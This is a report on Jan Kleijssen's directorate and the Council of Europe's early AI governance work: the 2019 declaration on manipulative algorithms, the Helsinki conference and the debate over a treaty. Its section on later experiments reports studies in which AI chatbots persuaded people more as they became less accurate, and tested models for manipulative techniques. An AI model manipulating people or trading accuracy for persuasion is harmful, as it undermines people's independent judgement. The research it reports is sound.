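# Jan Kleijssen and the 2019 groundwork for Council of Europe AI regulation

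## What did the Council of Europe and Kleijssen's directorate do about AI before 2019?

Jan Kleijssen, an international lawyer, ran the Council of Europe directorate responsible for the information society and crime from 2011 to February 2023, and his work included artificial intelligence (AI). Before 2019, the organisation had produced studies, principles and advice on AI, but no binding rules written specifically for it. In 2019, its member governments opened a formal inquiry into a legal framework for AI, possibly a treaty.

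The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that ten states founded in 1949. It had 47 members in 2019 and has 46 now. It is separate from the European Union and from the European Council, which is an EU body. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its 27 member states, whereas the Council of Europe drafts treaties that each state can choose to join. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state has ratified. People who believe a state has broken the convention can go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind that state.

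### Who decides, and what force the texts have

The Statute of the Council of Europe, its 1949 founding treaty, makes the Committee of Ministers the decision-making body. The committee consists of the member states' foreign ministers, who have one vote each. In practice, their permanent representatives in Strasbourg, the Ministers' Deputies, take most of the decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose 306 members come from national parliaments, can debate a subject and send the ministers a recommendation. The ministers try to reply within six months, but they need not agree with it. The Statute also excludes national defence from the organisation's scope, which limits what it can do about military AI.

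A recommendation from the Assembly is a request to the ministers, while one from the Committee of Ministers is guidance to the member states. The ministers may ask governments to report on how they have followed this guidance, but it is not binding, as the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts* explains. A declaration by the ministers is a political statement and creates no legal duty either. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify, or formally accept, it. Some are framework conventions, which set general principles and let each state choose how to carry them out.

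Non-binding rules can still change what governments do. In *Justice and beyond*, a Justice Trends interview from about 2021, Kleijssen gave the example of the European Prison Rules. He called them "soft law" because they are not a treaty, but said many member states have made them binding domestically. Each state chose whether to do this, and a government that ignores a recommendation does not break a treaty.

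### Kleijssen's post

Before he took up his last post in 2011, Kleijssen had worked for most of the offices that a treaty proposal has to pass through. He joined the staff in 1983 as a lawyer with the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the Court. From 1990 to 1999 he was secretary to the Assembly's Political Affairs Committee, where he worked on the admission of new member states. He then headed the Secretary General's private office until 2004. From 2006 to 2011 he was director of standard-setting (the preparation of treaties and recommendations) in the human rights directorate general.

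His new title was Director of Information Society and Action against Crime. He had a staff of about 200, according to a biography for a security conference (Swiss Cyber Storm, *Jan Kleijssen*, 2025). AI was one of the many subjects they dealt with, along with freedom of expression, data protection, internet governance, cybercrime, terrorism, prisons, corruption and money laundering.

A director in the secretariat has no vote. Under the Statute of the Council of Europe, the secretariat serves the ministers and the Assembly, and the Secretary General answers to the ministers for its work. Staff must declare that they will take no instructions from any government. They handle the daily work of organising the committees, explaining the procedure to new members, supplying drafts and writing the explanatory memoranda that accompany conventions and recommendations. This gives them influence over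 what the members consider, though the members can change or refuse it.

According to Swiss Cyber Storm, Kleijssen initiated the partnership status that the Council of Europe gave to private companies and their associations. The partners included Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Fourteen partners joined through an exchange of letters in November 2017, and two more followed in May 2018. That month the companies met the Committee of Ministers, with AI as one of the subjects for further cooperation.

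It is harder to establish when Kleijssen himself took up AI. *Jan Kleijssen Director*, the Council of Europe's list of his speeches and articles, has titles on internet freedom, data protection, cybercrime, terrorism and prisons up to 2017. The first speech with AI in its title is from February 2019. But the list has no speeches from 2018, when his staff began to serve an expert committee on AI, so it is weak evidence that he came to the subject late.

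### Three treaties as precedents

Kleijssen told Justice Trends that the Council of Europe, though a regional organisation, should write rules for AI, which companies sell worldwide, because it had set global benchmarks for technology before. He named three cases.

The oldest is the 1981 data protection convention, known as Convention 108 after its number in the treaty series. Kleijssen called it the first data protection convention by any international organisation and a precursor of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It restricts the processing of sensitive data, such as data on race, health, religion or political opinions, and gives people a right to see and correct data held about them. Patrick Penninckx, then head of the Information Society Department under Kleijssen, counted 54 countries in the convention in his slides *Council of Europe action in the field of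 Information Society* (2019). The Council of Europe itself had fewer members.

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime commits states to criminalise certain computer offences and to help one another investigate them. When Kleijssen gave the interview, 65 countries had ratified it, many of them outside Europe, and he described it as the world's only treaty on cybercrime.

Kleijssen's third case came from biomedicine. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 gives the interests and welfare of the human being priority over the sole interest of society or science. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, the Council of Europe negotiated an additional protocol to the convention banning human cloning. Kleijssen used the protocol to show that the organisation could react quickly.

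Thorbjørn Jagland, the Secretary General at the time, made a similar argument in *Ready for future challenges* (2019). He listed the data protection and cybercrime conventions among the instruments the organisation had used to apply human rights to specific problems, and called for legal standards on AI as well.

The precedents show that non-European states will join a Strasbourg treaty on technology, but they are weaker evidence that one can be agreed quickly. Kleijssen could point to a protocol on foreign terrorist fighters that took seven weeks to negotiate after terrorist attacks in Paris. Convention 108 is a closer comparison, and its modernisation was slow. In 2017 the bureau of the treaty's committee regretted that the work was still unfinished after six years, and the states adopted the new version only on 18 May 2018. Cloning was also an easier subject than AI, because the cloning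 protocol banned a single procedure. AI has a great many uses, and governments themselves were adopting some of them, as Kleijssen pointed out in the same interview.

### What the Assembly asked for in 2017

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had raised the matter two years before the ministers opened their inquiry. In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, a recommendation of 28 April 2017, Assembly members complained that lawmakers were struggling to keep up with technology. They wanted human beings to remain responsible for what an AI system does, even when nobody ordered the harmful act, and every machine to stay under human control, so that people could take back any power they had given it. They also asked for common standards for courts that use AI, a right to refuse profiling, and a right for elderly and disabled people to choose contact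 with a human being over a robot.

The Assembly's demands were large, but it proposed "guidelines" on all of them and did not ask for a treaty on AI. The only treaty work it asked for was the modernisation of Convention 108, which was already under way.

The replies were even more cautious. The Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), in which governments oversee this field, responded in June with the Council of Europe's *CDMSI comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102 (2017)* (2017). It pointed to existing recommendations on business and on internet freedom, and to a report on algorithms that it was preparing. The ministers answered in October with the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). They agreed with the "general thrust" of the request and referred the Assembly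 to work in progress on bioethics, disability and data protection. They noted the proposals for guidelines and said that current activities would address some of them, but promised no new instrument on AI.

Governments could disagree even over guidelines. In January 2017, the committee of Convention 108 adopted guidelines on big data, the analysis of very large data sets. According to CR International's *Guidelines on Protecting Individuals' Personal Data in a World of Big Data* (2017), Germany and Ireland objected, and Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained.

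### Studies and principles in 2018

In March 2018, the Council of Europe published *Algorithms and Human Rights*, prepared by a committee of 13 experts with Benjamin Wagner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, as rapporteur. They examined the rights that automated decisions can affect, including fair trial, privacy, free expression, equal treatment and free elections. They repeatedly noted that having a human sign off on a decision may change little, because that person may lack the time or knowledge to do more than approve what the software has prepared.

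The experts wrote that it was unclear whether effective regulation was "even feasible" while many of the technologies were so young, and that there was far too little information for well-founded decisions. But they also held that states, not companies, were responsible for making algorithms accountable, and they suspected that some of the talk about "ethics" might be a "tactical move" by those who hoped to avoid strict rules. Their nine conclusions included human rights impact assessments before public authorities use such systems, certification and audits, and close attention to algorithms in election campaigns. In the last conclusion, they asked the Council of Europe to work towards standard-setting instruments "for guidance to member states", which suggests a recommendation more than a treaty. A notice at the front of the study attributes the opinions to the experts, so the study did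 not commit the organisation to anything.

Dunja Mijatović, the Commissioner for Human Rights, used the firmest language of the year. In the Council of Europe's *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*, a comment of 3 July 2018, she described software that had wrongly denied people healthcare and disability benefits, and warned that biased data could make discrimination look objective. She concluded that AI "requires strict regulations". She did not say whether she meant national laws or a treaty, and she started from existing standards, such as the Court's case law and the modernised Convention 108. Her comment was not binding on governments, though it could put pressure on them.

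In December the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of experts from the 47 member states, adopted an ethical charter on AI in the courts. The Council of Europe presented it as the first European text of its kind. The charter has five principles:

- respect for fundamental rights
- non-discrimination
- quality and security of the data and models
- transparency, impartiality and fairness
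- control by the user

The last principle means, for example, that judges can go back to the decisions and data behind a result and can depart from it in the case before them. In the Council of Europe's presentation note *The CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence* (2018), the secretariat said it hoped the principles would become a "reference point". They were not binding on courts or software companies, but CEPEJ offered to help states apply them.

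The modernised Convention 108 came closest to binding law on AI in these years. It included a right not to be subject to a significant decision based on automated processing alone without a chance to give one's views, and a right to learn the reasoning behind such processing. But it was a treaty about personal data, and states still had to ratify the changes. The Council of Europe's work on AI itself remained advisory. In October 2019, an information note described the organisation's AI activities so far as "studies, guidelines and recommendations" (Council of Europe, 2019).

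### A small committee with an open mandate

Kleijssen's directorate was most directly involved in MSI-AUT, the expert committee on automated data processing, AI and human rights. The Committee of Ministers set it up for 2018 and 2019 to follow up the study on algorithms. Its terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing*, provide for preparing a "possible" standard-setting instrument and leave its legal form open. The committee was also to study how AI affects human rights, as guidance for future standards. Its third task, on defamation law and which country's courts should hear defamation cases, had little to do with AI.

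MSI-AUT had 13 members. The CDMSI chose seven of them to represent governments, and the Secretary General appointed six independent experts. They were to meet twice a year for two days, on a budget of €34,100 a year. About 200 people worked for Kleijssen, and the committee's secretariat had half of one administrator's post and half of one assistant's. The committee was also low in the hierarchy, reporting to the CDMSI, which answered to the ministers.

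The committee's first meeting took place in Strasbourg on 6 and 7 March 2018. Kleijssen did not attend, and the minutes, the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2018), record apologies from him and Penninckx. Silvia Grundmann, who headed the media and internet division, opened the meeting and told the members that the directorate considered their subject very important. Charlotte Altenhöner-Dion, also on Kleijssen's staff, was the committee's secretary. Google, Deutsche Telekom and Reporters Without Borders sent observers.

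The members elected Luukas Ilves of the Lisbon Council, a think tank, as chair. They decided to discuss AI's main properties, such as autonomy and the ability to learn, rather than try to define it. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics at Birmingham, took on a study of who is responsible when AI systems make decisions. The members considered two texts for the "possible" instrument, neither of them a treaty. One was a recommendation to governments on algorithms and human rights, and the other was a shorter document, "possibly a declaration", on the power of algorithms to manipulate opinions and democratic processes.

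## What did the February 2019 declaration say about manipulation by algorithms?

The shorter of MSI-AUT's two planned texts reached the Committee of Ministers first. On 13 February 2019, the Ministers' Deputies adopted it as the Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019), which is under three pages long. They warned of a "growing threat" to people's right to form opinions and make decisions independently of automated systems, and encouraged the 47 member states to respond.

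### From first draft to adoption

When the experts first discussed the idea in March 2018, they wanted to base it on Articles 9 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect freedom of thought and freedom of expression. The Council of Europe's minutes of that meeting also mention "cognitive sovereignty", which roughly means a person's control over their own mind. The final declaration contains the phrase but cites neither article.

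By their second meeting, on 17 and 18 September 2018, the experts had a first draft, which they decided to narrow. They settled on four messages, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2018):

- Data can cause problems that go beyond privacy and the protection of personal data.
- Gathering data on a large scale changes the conditions in which everyone lives, including people who gain nothing from the technology.
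- The possible manipulative effects of algorithms need more study.
- Governments need to reassess whether their election rules still work in the digital age.

The result was the Council of Europe's *Draft Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2018), dated 16 November. The CDMSI took it up at its meeting of 27 to 30 November, expressed "wide support" for it, amended some of the wording and sent it to the ministers, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report* (2018). The committee also handled a declaration on journalism at that meeting, and prepared two versions of it in case Russia objected to one.

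In March 2019 Penninckx thanked the experts for a declaration that the ministers had adopted "swiftly and without change", as the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2019) puts it. He was right about the speed, since less than three months had passed since the November draft. But the wording did change, first in the CDMSI and again before adoption:

| Subject | Experts, 16 November | CDMSI, 30 November | Ministers, 13 February |
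|---|---|---|---|
| What machine learning can influence | A person's course of action | Adds "emotions and thoughts" | As in the CDMSI version |
| Legal guarantees | "appropriate measures" against "interference" | "appropriate and proportionate measures" against "illegitimate interference" | As in the CDMSI version |
| Data used to sort and target people | "massive amounts" | "massive amounts" | No mention of the amount |
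| Comparable information for voters | "must" | "must" | "should" |
| Economic abuse | "monopolies" | "monopolies" | "position of market power" |
| Oversight of algorithms | Development, deployment and use | Development, deployment and use | Adds design |

The CDMSI's changes matter more than the later ones. The phrase "emotions and thoughts" made the warning more dramatic, and the Council of Europe's press office put it near the top of its announcement, *Algorithmic processes risk being used to manipulate social and political behaviours*. The words "proportionate" and "illegitimate" softened the warning, because they imply that some influence on people's decisions is acceptable and needs no legal remedy.

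Between the CDMSI's approval and the ministers' adoption, "must" became "should" in five places. The declaration is non-binding, so this had no legal effect, but it softened the tone. One "must" remained, in the sentence on securing the rights in the European Convention, which already binds every member state. The ministers kept the experts' whole argument and all their requests, so "without change" fairly describes the substance but not the wording.

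Kleijssen's staff organised this work. Charlotte Altenhöner-Dion was still the experts' secretary, and Penninckx and several colleagues attended the meetings. It is unclear who wrote the first draft. The Council of Europe's news item *MSI-AUT experts examined the human rights impact of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2018) credits rapporteurs with the first outlines, but the meeting reports name rapporteurs only for other texts.

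Kleijssen welcomed the experts in September 2018 and told them that AI was a priority across the organisation and that a conference in Helsinki was being prepared. By then he was representing the Council of Europe as an observer in the European Union's high-level group on AI, and in November the CDMSI heard that he was coordinating the secretariat departments that dealt with AI. He was therefore working on the subject earlier than his list of speeches suggests. In March 2019 he repeated that AI was a priority, thanked the experts for their part in the Helsinki conference and outlined the work to come. The meeting reports do not link him to any particular wording in the declaration.

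### The argument

The ministers' argument starts with data collection. People hand over data in return for small conveniences, and few know how much their everyday devices collect. These data train machine-learning systems, which rank search results, predict and shape what people want, and are sometimes used to experiment on people's behaviour.

Computers can also infer intimate details from data that seem harmless. This makes it possible to sort people into categories, which can deepen social, religious or economic segregation, and to micro-target them with messages based on their profiles.

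The ministers wrote that machine learning can increasingly affect people's emotions and thoughts and change what they were going to do, "sometimes subliminally", or without their noticing. Such personalised persuasion may damage people's "cognitive autonomy", their ability to form opinions and decide for themselves. Human rights, democracy and the rule of law all rest on the belief that people are independent moral agents, so the ministers thought this could also damage the foundations of the Council of Europe.

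The step from prediction to influence is the weakest. A campaign may correctly infer that a voter is anxious and still fail to change how that person votes. The ministers cited earlier Council of Europe texts but no study of whether such persuasion works. They called its effects "underexplored", yet described the threat as growing. The experts had been more careful in September, when they wrote of "possible" manipulative effects that needed further analysis. The ministers' case was precautionary. A government may reasonably act on a serious risk before it has the evidence, and the ministers also called for independent research.

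### Why data protection was not enough

Data protection law mainly gives people rights over the processing of their own data. The modernised Convention 108, for example, lets people learn the reasoning behind an automated decision about them. The ministers thought that this kind of protection would not cover some harms. Large-scale systems favour certain values over others and so change the environment in which people get information and make choices. This affects even people who do not use the systems, and the data involved need not be personal.

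The declaration's passage on elections mentions "political redlining", in which a campaign addresses only the voters it is most likely to influence. Suppose a party's model uses neighbourhood statistics to predict that hardly anyone in an area will change their vote, and the party stops campaigning there. The residents then hear less about the election than other voters do. Nobody has leaked their data or sent them a misleading message, and a right to see their own files would help them little. The ministers therefore asked governments to consider "additional protective frameworks" for data, but did not describe any.

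### The Cambridge Analytica affair

On 17 March 2018, ten days after the experts' first meeting ended, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The firm was a British political consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The data came from a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. The app also collected data on their Facebook friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Cambridge Analytica advertised that it could infer people's personalities from such data and use them to target political messages. Nobody has shown that its profiles changed the result of an election.

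The affair made the experts' subject a public concern. Digital Watch (2018), an internet policy newsletter, linked a jump in online searches about privacy that month to the affair. In a June speech published in EuroDIG's *Keynotes 01 2018* (2018), Claudia Luciani, who ran a different Council of Europe directorate, named the micro-targeting of voters among the dangers to fair elections. She said that existing limits on money in elections mostly did not apply to social media.

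The ministers did not name Cambridge Analytica in the declaration, and the affair cannot have prompted it, because the experts had proposed a text on manipulation before the story broke. The affair may help explain why governments supported the text so readily and why the press release emphasized micro-targeting so strongly.

### What the ministers asked for

The ministers wanted senior officials to give priority to the problem of manipulation, since it often falls between the responsibilities of existing authorities. They wanted governments to ensure effective legal guarantees against illegitimate interference, and to teach people how much data their devices produce and what algorithms do with it. Companies were to become fairer and more transparent under the guidance of public institutions. The ministers also asked states to support research into uses of the technology that would improve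 equality and welfare.

On elections, the Committee of Ministers asked governments to review the rules on political communication so that voters could get comparable information from across the political spectrum. Kleijssen's directorate and the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, quoted this request in full in their *Joint Report on Digital Technologies and Elections* (2019), adopted in June. The report found that states had written their campaign rules for the offline world, so the rules had little force against digital advertising.

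Most of these requests committed governments to very little. The ministers asked them to "consider" or "assess" the need for new rules, set no deadline and did not ask anyone to report back. They left the hardest problem, where persuasion becomes manipulation, to "open-ended, informed and inclusive public debates" in the member states. They suggested that unacceptable manipulation may be subliminal, exploit "existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases", "and/or" encroach on the "independence and authenticity" of a person's decision. The "and/or" means that one of these can be enough.

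### An advertisement for anxious voters

A party that wants tougher policing could, for example, buy data on people's browsing and shopping and use software to find those who read about burglaries late at night and recently bought locks. It could then show these people a video of a break-in with the slogan "Your street could be next", and show other voters an advertisement about taxes.

The video is probably not subliminal, since the voters see it and know that it is political. However, they do not know that the party chose them because they seemed frightened. The ministers did not settle whether hidden selection makes a visible message subliminal. A video containing images too brief to notice would be an easier case.

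The party does exploit a vulnerability, because it looked for fearful voters and targeted them. Whether it also encroaches on independent decision-making depends on the circumstances. A voter who can look up the local burglary figures and hear from other parties still has a good chance to think the matter over. That chance shrinks if similar videos fill the voter's feed every night and the party hides its name. "Authenticity" is harder to apply, because the ministers gave no test for which of a person's decisions are really their own.

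A sceptic could object that ordinary advertising does the same. Insurers play on fear, shops exploit a well-known bias when they announce that an offer ends tonight, and politicians were frightening voters about crime long before Facebook existed. Targeting is also not always sinister. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) gives the example of a party that tells families about family aid and students about student benefits.

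The declaration does contain material for a reply. The ministers were worried about "fine grained" and personalised persuasion, and about technology that can "identify individual vulnerabilities". Unlike an insurer's poster, which shows everyone the same picture, the party in the example found particular frightened people and hid its reasons from them. The ministers also drew attention to the power of those who use such tools without democratic oversight.

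This reply separates the poster from the video, but it relies on other parts of the declaration, because the three marks do not mention personal data, scale or secrecy. Taken alone, they cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. The ministers presented them as questions for a public debate, and they work for that purpose, but a court or regulator would need a more exact test.

### What later experiments found

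Researchers have since tested some of what the ministers called underexplored, mostly with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving a model information about the person, such as their existing view and the reasons for it, increased its persuasive effect by only 0.43 percentage points on average. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence made a larger difference, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

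AI now persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. Limited to human speed and message length, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce quickly.

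These results support the ministers' general worry about automated persuasion more than their emphasis on micro-targeting. They do not settle the case of the anxious voters, because the models in the 2025 experiments relied on what participants had told the researchers, and nobody used shopping habits to find frightened people. The loss of accuracy also exposes a gap in the declaration, since falsehood is not one of the three marks. A chatbot that openly makes many dubious claims is not subliminal and need not exploit any particular weakness.

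Judging manipulation by technique alone is also risky. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Later rules on manipulation

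Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI that uses subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploits certain vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so anxiety about burglary would probably not count by itself. The Act's preamble addresses the sceptic's objection by stating that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

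The harm test makes the ban more precise than the declaration, but it works poorly for elections. One influenced vote is hardly a significant harm to the voter, though Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising would restrict the party in the example more directly. It allows online targeting with personal data only if people have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, and it forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

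The Council of Europe's own AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes a broader approach. Article 5 requires states that join to have measures that seek to protect their democratic processes where AI is involved, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The ability to form opinions freely is close to the declaration's central concern, though this doesn't prove that the declaration led to the article. The article bans no particular technique and lists no signs of manipulation, so each state must decide which kinds of persuasion to forbid.

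## What was argued and agreed at the Helsinki conference?

Two weeks after the ministers adopted their declaration on manipulation, about 400 people met in Helsinki to discuss AI more broadly. Finland, which chaired the Committee of Ministers until 17 May 2019, organised the conference with the Council of Europe. It was called "Governing the Game Changer" and took place in Finlandia Hall on 26 and 27 February. Most speakers who compared ethical codes with law thought codes were not enough. There was less agreement on whether AI needed a new treaty, and Jagland, the participants and Kleijssen each addressed the question differently.

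### Two days in Finlandia Hall

The Council of Europe (2019) had announced that more than 300 experts from governments, companies, universities, civil society and the media would attend. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs reported nearly 400 participants in *AI Conference at Finlandia Hall gathered nearly 400 participants*. The conference held one session each on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Karen Yeung, who was writing MSI-AUT's study on responsibility, chaired the human rights session. In an exhibition alongside the debates, Finland's justice ministry presented a project to remove personal details from court judgments, and the Russian company Pravoved.ru showed a "robot-lawyer".

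Finland's foreign minister, Timo Soini, opened the conference. In *Ulkoministeri Soinin puhe tekoälyseminaarissa*, he insisted that the rights people have offline must also hold online, and asked whether biased algorithms were harming some groups. He did not call for a treaty. Nicole Belloubet, the French justice minister, talked about a law France had passed two months earlier without needing an international agreement. It obliges online platforms to disclose who pays for sponsored content and gives courts an emergency procedure against false information, according to the Council of Europe's *Helsinki Conference on Artificial Intelligence*.

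### Ethics codes or binding law

By the time of the conference, companies, governments and campaigners had published many ethical codes for AI. David Kaye, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, thought such codes could usefully add to binding human rights law but were "not a substitute" for it (Council of Europe, *Governing the Game Changer*, conference brochure, 2019).

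Mijatović, the Commissioner for Human Rights, agreed that "injecting ethics" into AI was not enough. In her speech, *We need to act now and put human rights at the centre* (Council of Europe), she said that she could take a state to court if one of its officials harmed her, but "I cannot sue an algorithm". This slightly overstates the problem, because people can often sue the authority that uses the algorithm, but they have difficulty finding out what went wrong. Her example from Estonia illustrates this better. The authorities there had used software to reassess people's capacity to work, with incomplete health data and too few in-person interviews, and some disabled people reportedly lost benefits as a result.

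In the brochure's summary of the debates, the organisers wrote that speakers who mentioned soft law and ethics were "highly sceptical" of using them in place of hard law, or binding rules. Many of these speakers still found ethical guidelines useful alongside law. The Information Society Department, part of Kleijssen's directorate, prepared the brochure, so it is not an independent account, but other records of the conference are consistent with it. Brett Solomon of Access Now, a digital rights group, posted during the first day that the debate had to move from ethics to human rights because rights are enforceable. The Ethical Journalism Network's *Impacts of artificial intelligence development on human rights* (2019) reproduces his post.

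Someone can reject ethics as a substitute for law without seeing a need for a new treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights is already binding, and Kaye's sentence is consistent with simply enforcing it. Michael O'Flaherty, who directed the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, wanted to fit AI into the existing human rights system. Paul Mahoney, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, analysed how the convention could apply to AI. Mijatović also started from existing rights, and asked governments to strengthen independent oversight and to act when AI systems infringe those rights.

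Antti Häkkänen, Finland's justice minister, was more cautious. He named existing law, self-regulation and ethical guidelines together as the means of keeping technology in line with human rights. His ministry's press release, *Minister of Justice Häkkänen* (2019), includes the sentence "Self-regulation is also needed." He did not ask for new laws but accepted that they might become necessary, saying that legislators "must be ready to act, if needs arise" in new areas.

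Markku Suksi, a law professor at Åbo Akademi University who led the final session, thought it was impossible to regulate AI as a phenomenon. But he said lawmakers can and must regulate its procedures, its consequences and who is liable for them. He wanted regulation to enable the use of AI as well as limit it.

### What industry wanted

The industry speakers included John Frank, Microsoft's vice president for EU government affairs, who opened the exhibition, and Oliver Süme, chairman of the German internet association eco, who sat on the human rights panel. The organisers noted that Microsoft had talked about the responsibilities of private companies, but their selection of quotations includes none from either man. Kleijssen said in his closing remarks that "representatives of industry" had called for binding rules, as Kaye had, but he did not name the representatives.

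Microsoft's later statements suggest a narrower position. Cornelia Kutterer, another of the company's lobbyists, spoke in Berlin that November on a panel that Kleijssen chaired. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *Human Rights & AI Wrongs* (2019), she wanted governments to look for gaps in their laws, and she named facial recognition as the one area where Microsoft had clearly said that new laws were necessary. In January 2020 Frank was still describing ethics as an essential foundation, according to Microsoft's *Listen Brussels Bytes podcast featuring John Frank* (2020). A company that sells facial recognition and faces public criticism for it can want a law on that technology without wanting a treaty on AI in general. These statements are not evidence of what eco wanted.

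### Three versions of the next step

Jagland raised the idea of a treaty on the first morning. In *High level Conference*, Jagland (2019) argued that the Council of Europe needed both binding and non-binding frameworks, including "the possibility of a binding Framework Convention" on the design, development and use of AI. He asked the audience for ideas to inform the organisation's approach.

The participants adopted the 12 points of the Council of Europe's *Conclusions from the Conference* (2019) late the next morning. The timetable allowed 45 minutes for reports on the three sessions, a discussion and the adoption, which left little time to negotiate the wording. In point 12, they asked the Council of Europe to continue writing recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct for particular sectors and to monitor AI's effects on democratic societies. They also asked it to continue to "identify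 possible gaps" in how existing rules apply and how well authorities can enforce them, and "on this basis, assess the need for further measures".

The participants thus wanted the organisation to find the gaps first and then decide whether to do anything more. "Further measures" could equally mean a treaty or another set of guidelines. The participants did not mention a new legal instrument in any of the 12 points.

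Kleijssen then gave the closing remarks with Pekka Puustinen, a senior official of the Finnish foreign ministry. In the published text, the Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), Kleijssen promised that the organisation would examine existing rules for gaps, continue to produce recommendations, guidelines and professional codes for particular sectors, and "explore the feasibility of a legal instrument" that set a general framework for AI.

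| | Jagland, 26 February | Conclusions, 27 February | Kleijssen, 27 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible new rules | "binding Framework Convention" | "further measures" | "legal instrument" with a general framework |
| What would happen next | New thinking that includes this possibility | Assess the need, on the basis of any gaps | Explore the feasibility |

Kleijssen's first two steps were already in point 12, but the third went beyond it. He named a treaty, although the participants had left open what kind of measure might follow. They had also made any further measure depend on the gaps, a condition he did not attach to the feasibility work. Showing that a treaty was feasible would not show that it was necessary, since governments might well be able to agree on a text that added little to their existing laws.

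Kleijssen did not go as far as Jagland, since he used neither "binding" nor "convention", but their positions were closer than this wording suggests. He had classed recommendations and guidelines as "non-legislative measures" in his second step, so the "legal instrument" in the third was presumably a treaty, and a treaty that sets a general framework is more or less a framework convention. He was firmer than Jagland in one respect, because he said "we will" where Jagland had spoken of a possibility.

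Kleijssen's wording suited a director who had no vote. A government that doubted the need for a treaty could still accept a study of whether one was feasible, and in September the ministers asked their new committee to examine feasibility. He also wasn't announcing a policy of his own, since the Secretary General had proposed something stronger the day before.

The Council of Europe's press office was more reserved than either of them. In its summary of the conclusions, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the point on the organisation's own tasks covers monitoring and sector-specific guidance, but not the gaps or further measures.

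### Risk assessment, human review and remedies

Four of the other conclusions were more practical. Suppose a city uses software to decide who gets social housing. Under point 9, the city would have to assess the software's risks. Under point 4, it should also ask whether the software was suitable for this purpose, throughout its life and not just before the purchase. A human reviewer should be able to examine how the software ranked an applicant.

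A family that alleged discrimination would have an effective remedy, even if a private landlord had used the software, because point 9 covers both the public and private sectors. Point 6 requires effective supervision and democratic oversight of AI's design, development and use. The participants accepted in point 10 that AI can support trained judges, but insisted that humans must keep control over the content of the law.

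Some of these demands are weaker than they sound. The participants wanted automated processes to be "scrutinisable to a human reviewer", which would allow a person to check a decision but would not require anyone to do so. They did not specify who should supervise the city or what should happen if it skipped the risk assessment. They wrote "must" about risk assessment, remedies and oversight but only "should" about human review, and they did not propose a way to make any of these demands legally binding. In point 11 they described ethical guidelines and self-regulation as "additional tools", secondary to the existing human rights treaties. This at least put them closer to Kaye than to a policy of leaving AI to voluntary codes.

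### Kleijssen's case for binding rules

In Helsinki, Kleijssen asked whether AI needed ethical frameworks or binding rules. He did not answer outright, but he clearly leaned toward binding rules. He called for oversight bodies with strong mandates and enforcement powers, and he treated ethics as a step toward law. In biomedicine, ethics had led to the Oviedo Convention and the ban on human cloning, which he called a "prime example of a red line".

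Kleijssen was blunter in *How to regulate the development of artificial intelligence?*, an undated statement on the Council of Europe's website. He wrote that "we clearly need regulation" so that human beings and not mathematical models take the essential decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a 2023 lecture in Leiden, he recalled that he had "pushed hard" for the Council of Europe to deal with AI governance.

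Kleijssen's main argument was that "we cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard", as he put it in a March 2022 interview, Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*. A company or public authority can ignore its own code of ethics without breaking any law, and the person it harms has nothing to rely on. He had told Justice Trends in 2021 that ethical charters do not offer the necessary guarantees because they are not binding. He still saw some use in them, since lawmakers can draw on them when deciding what to regulate.

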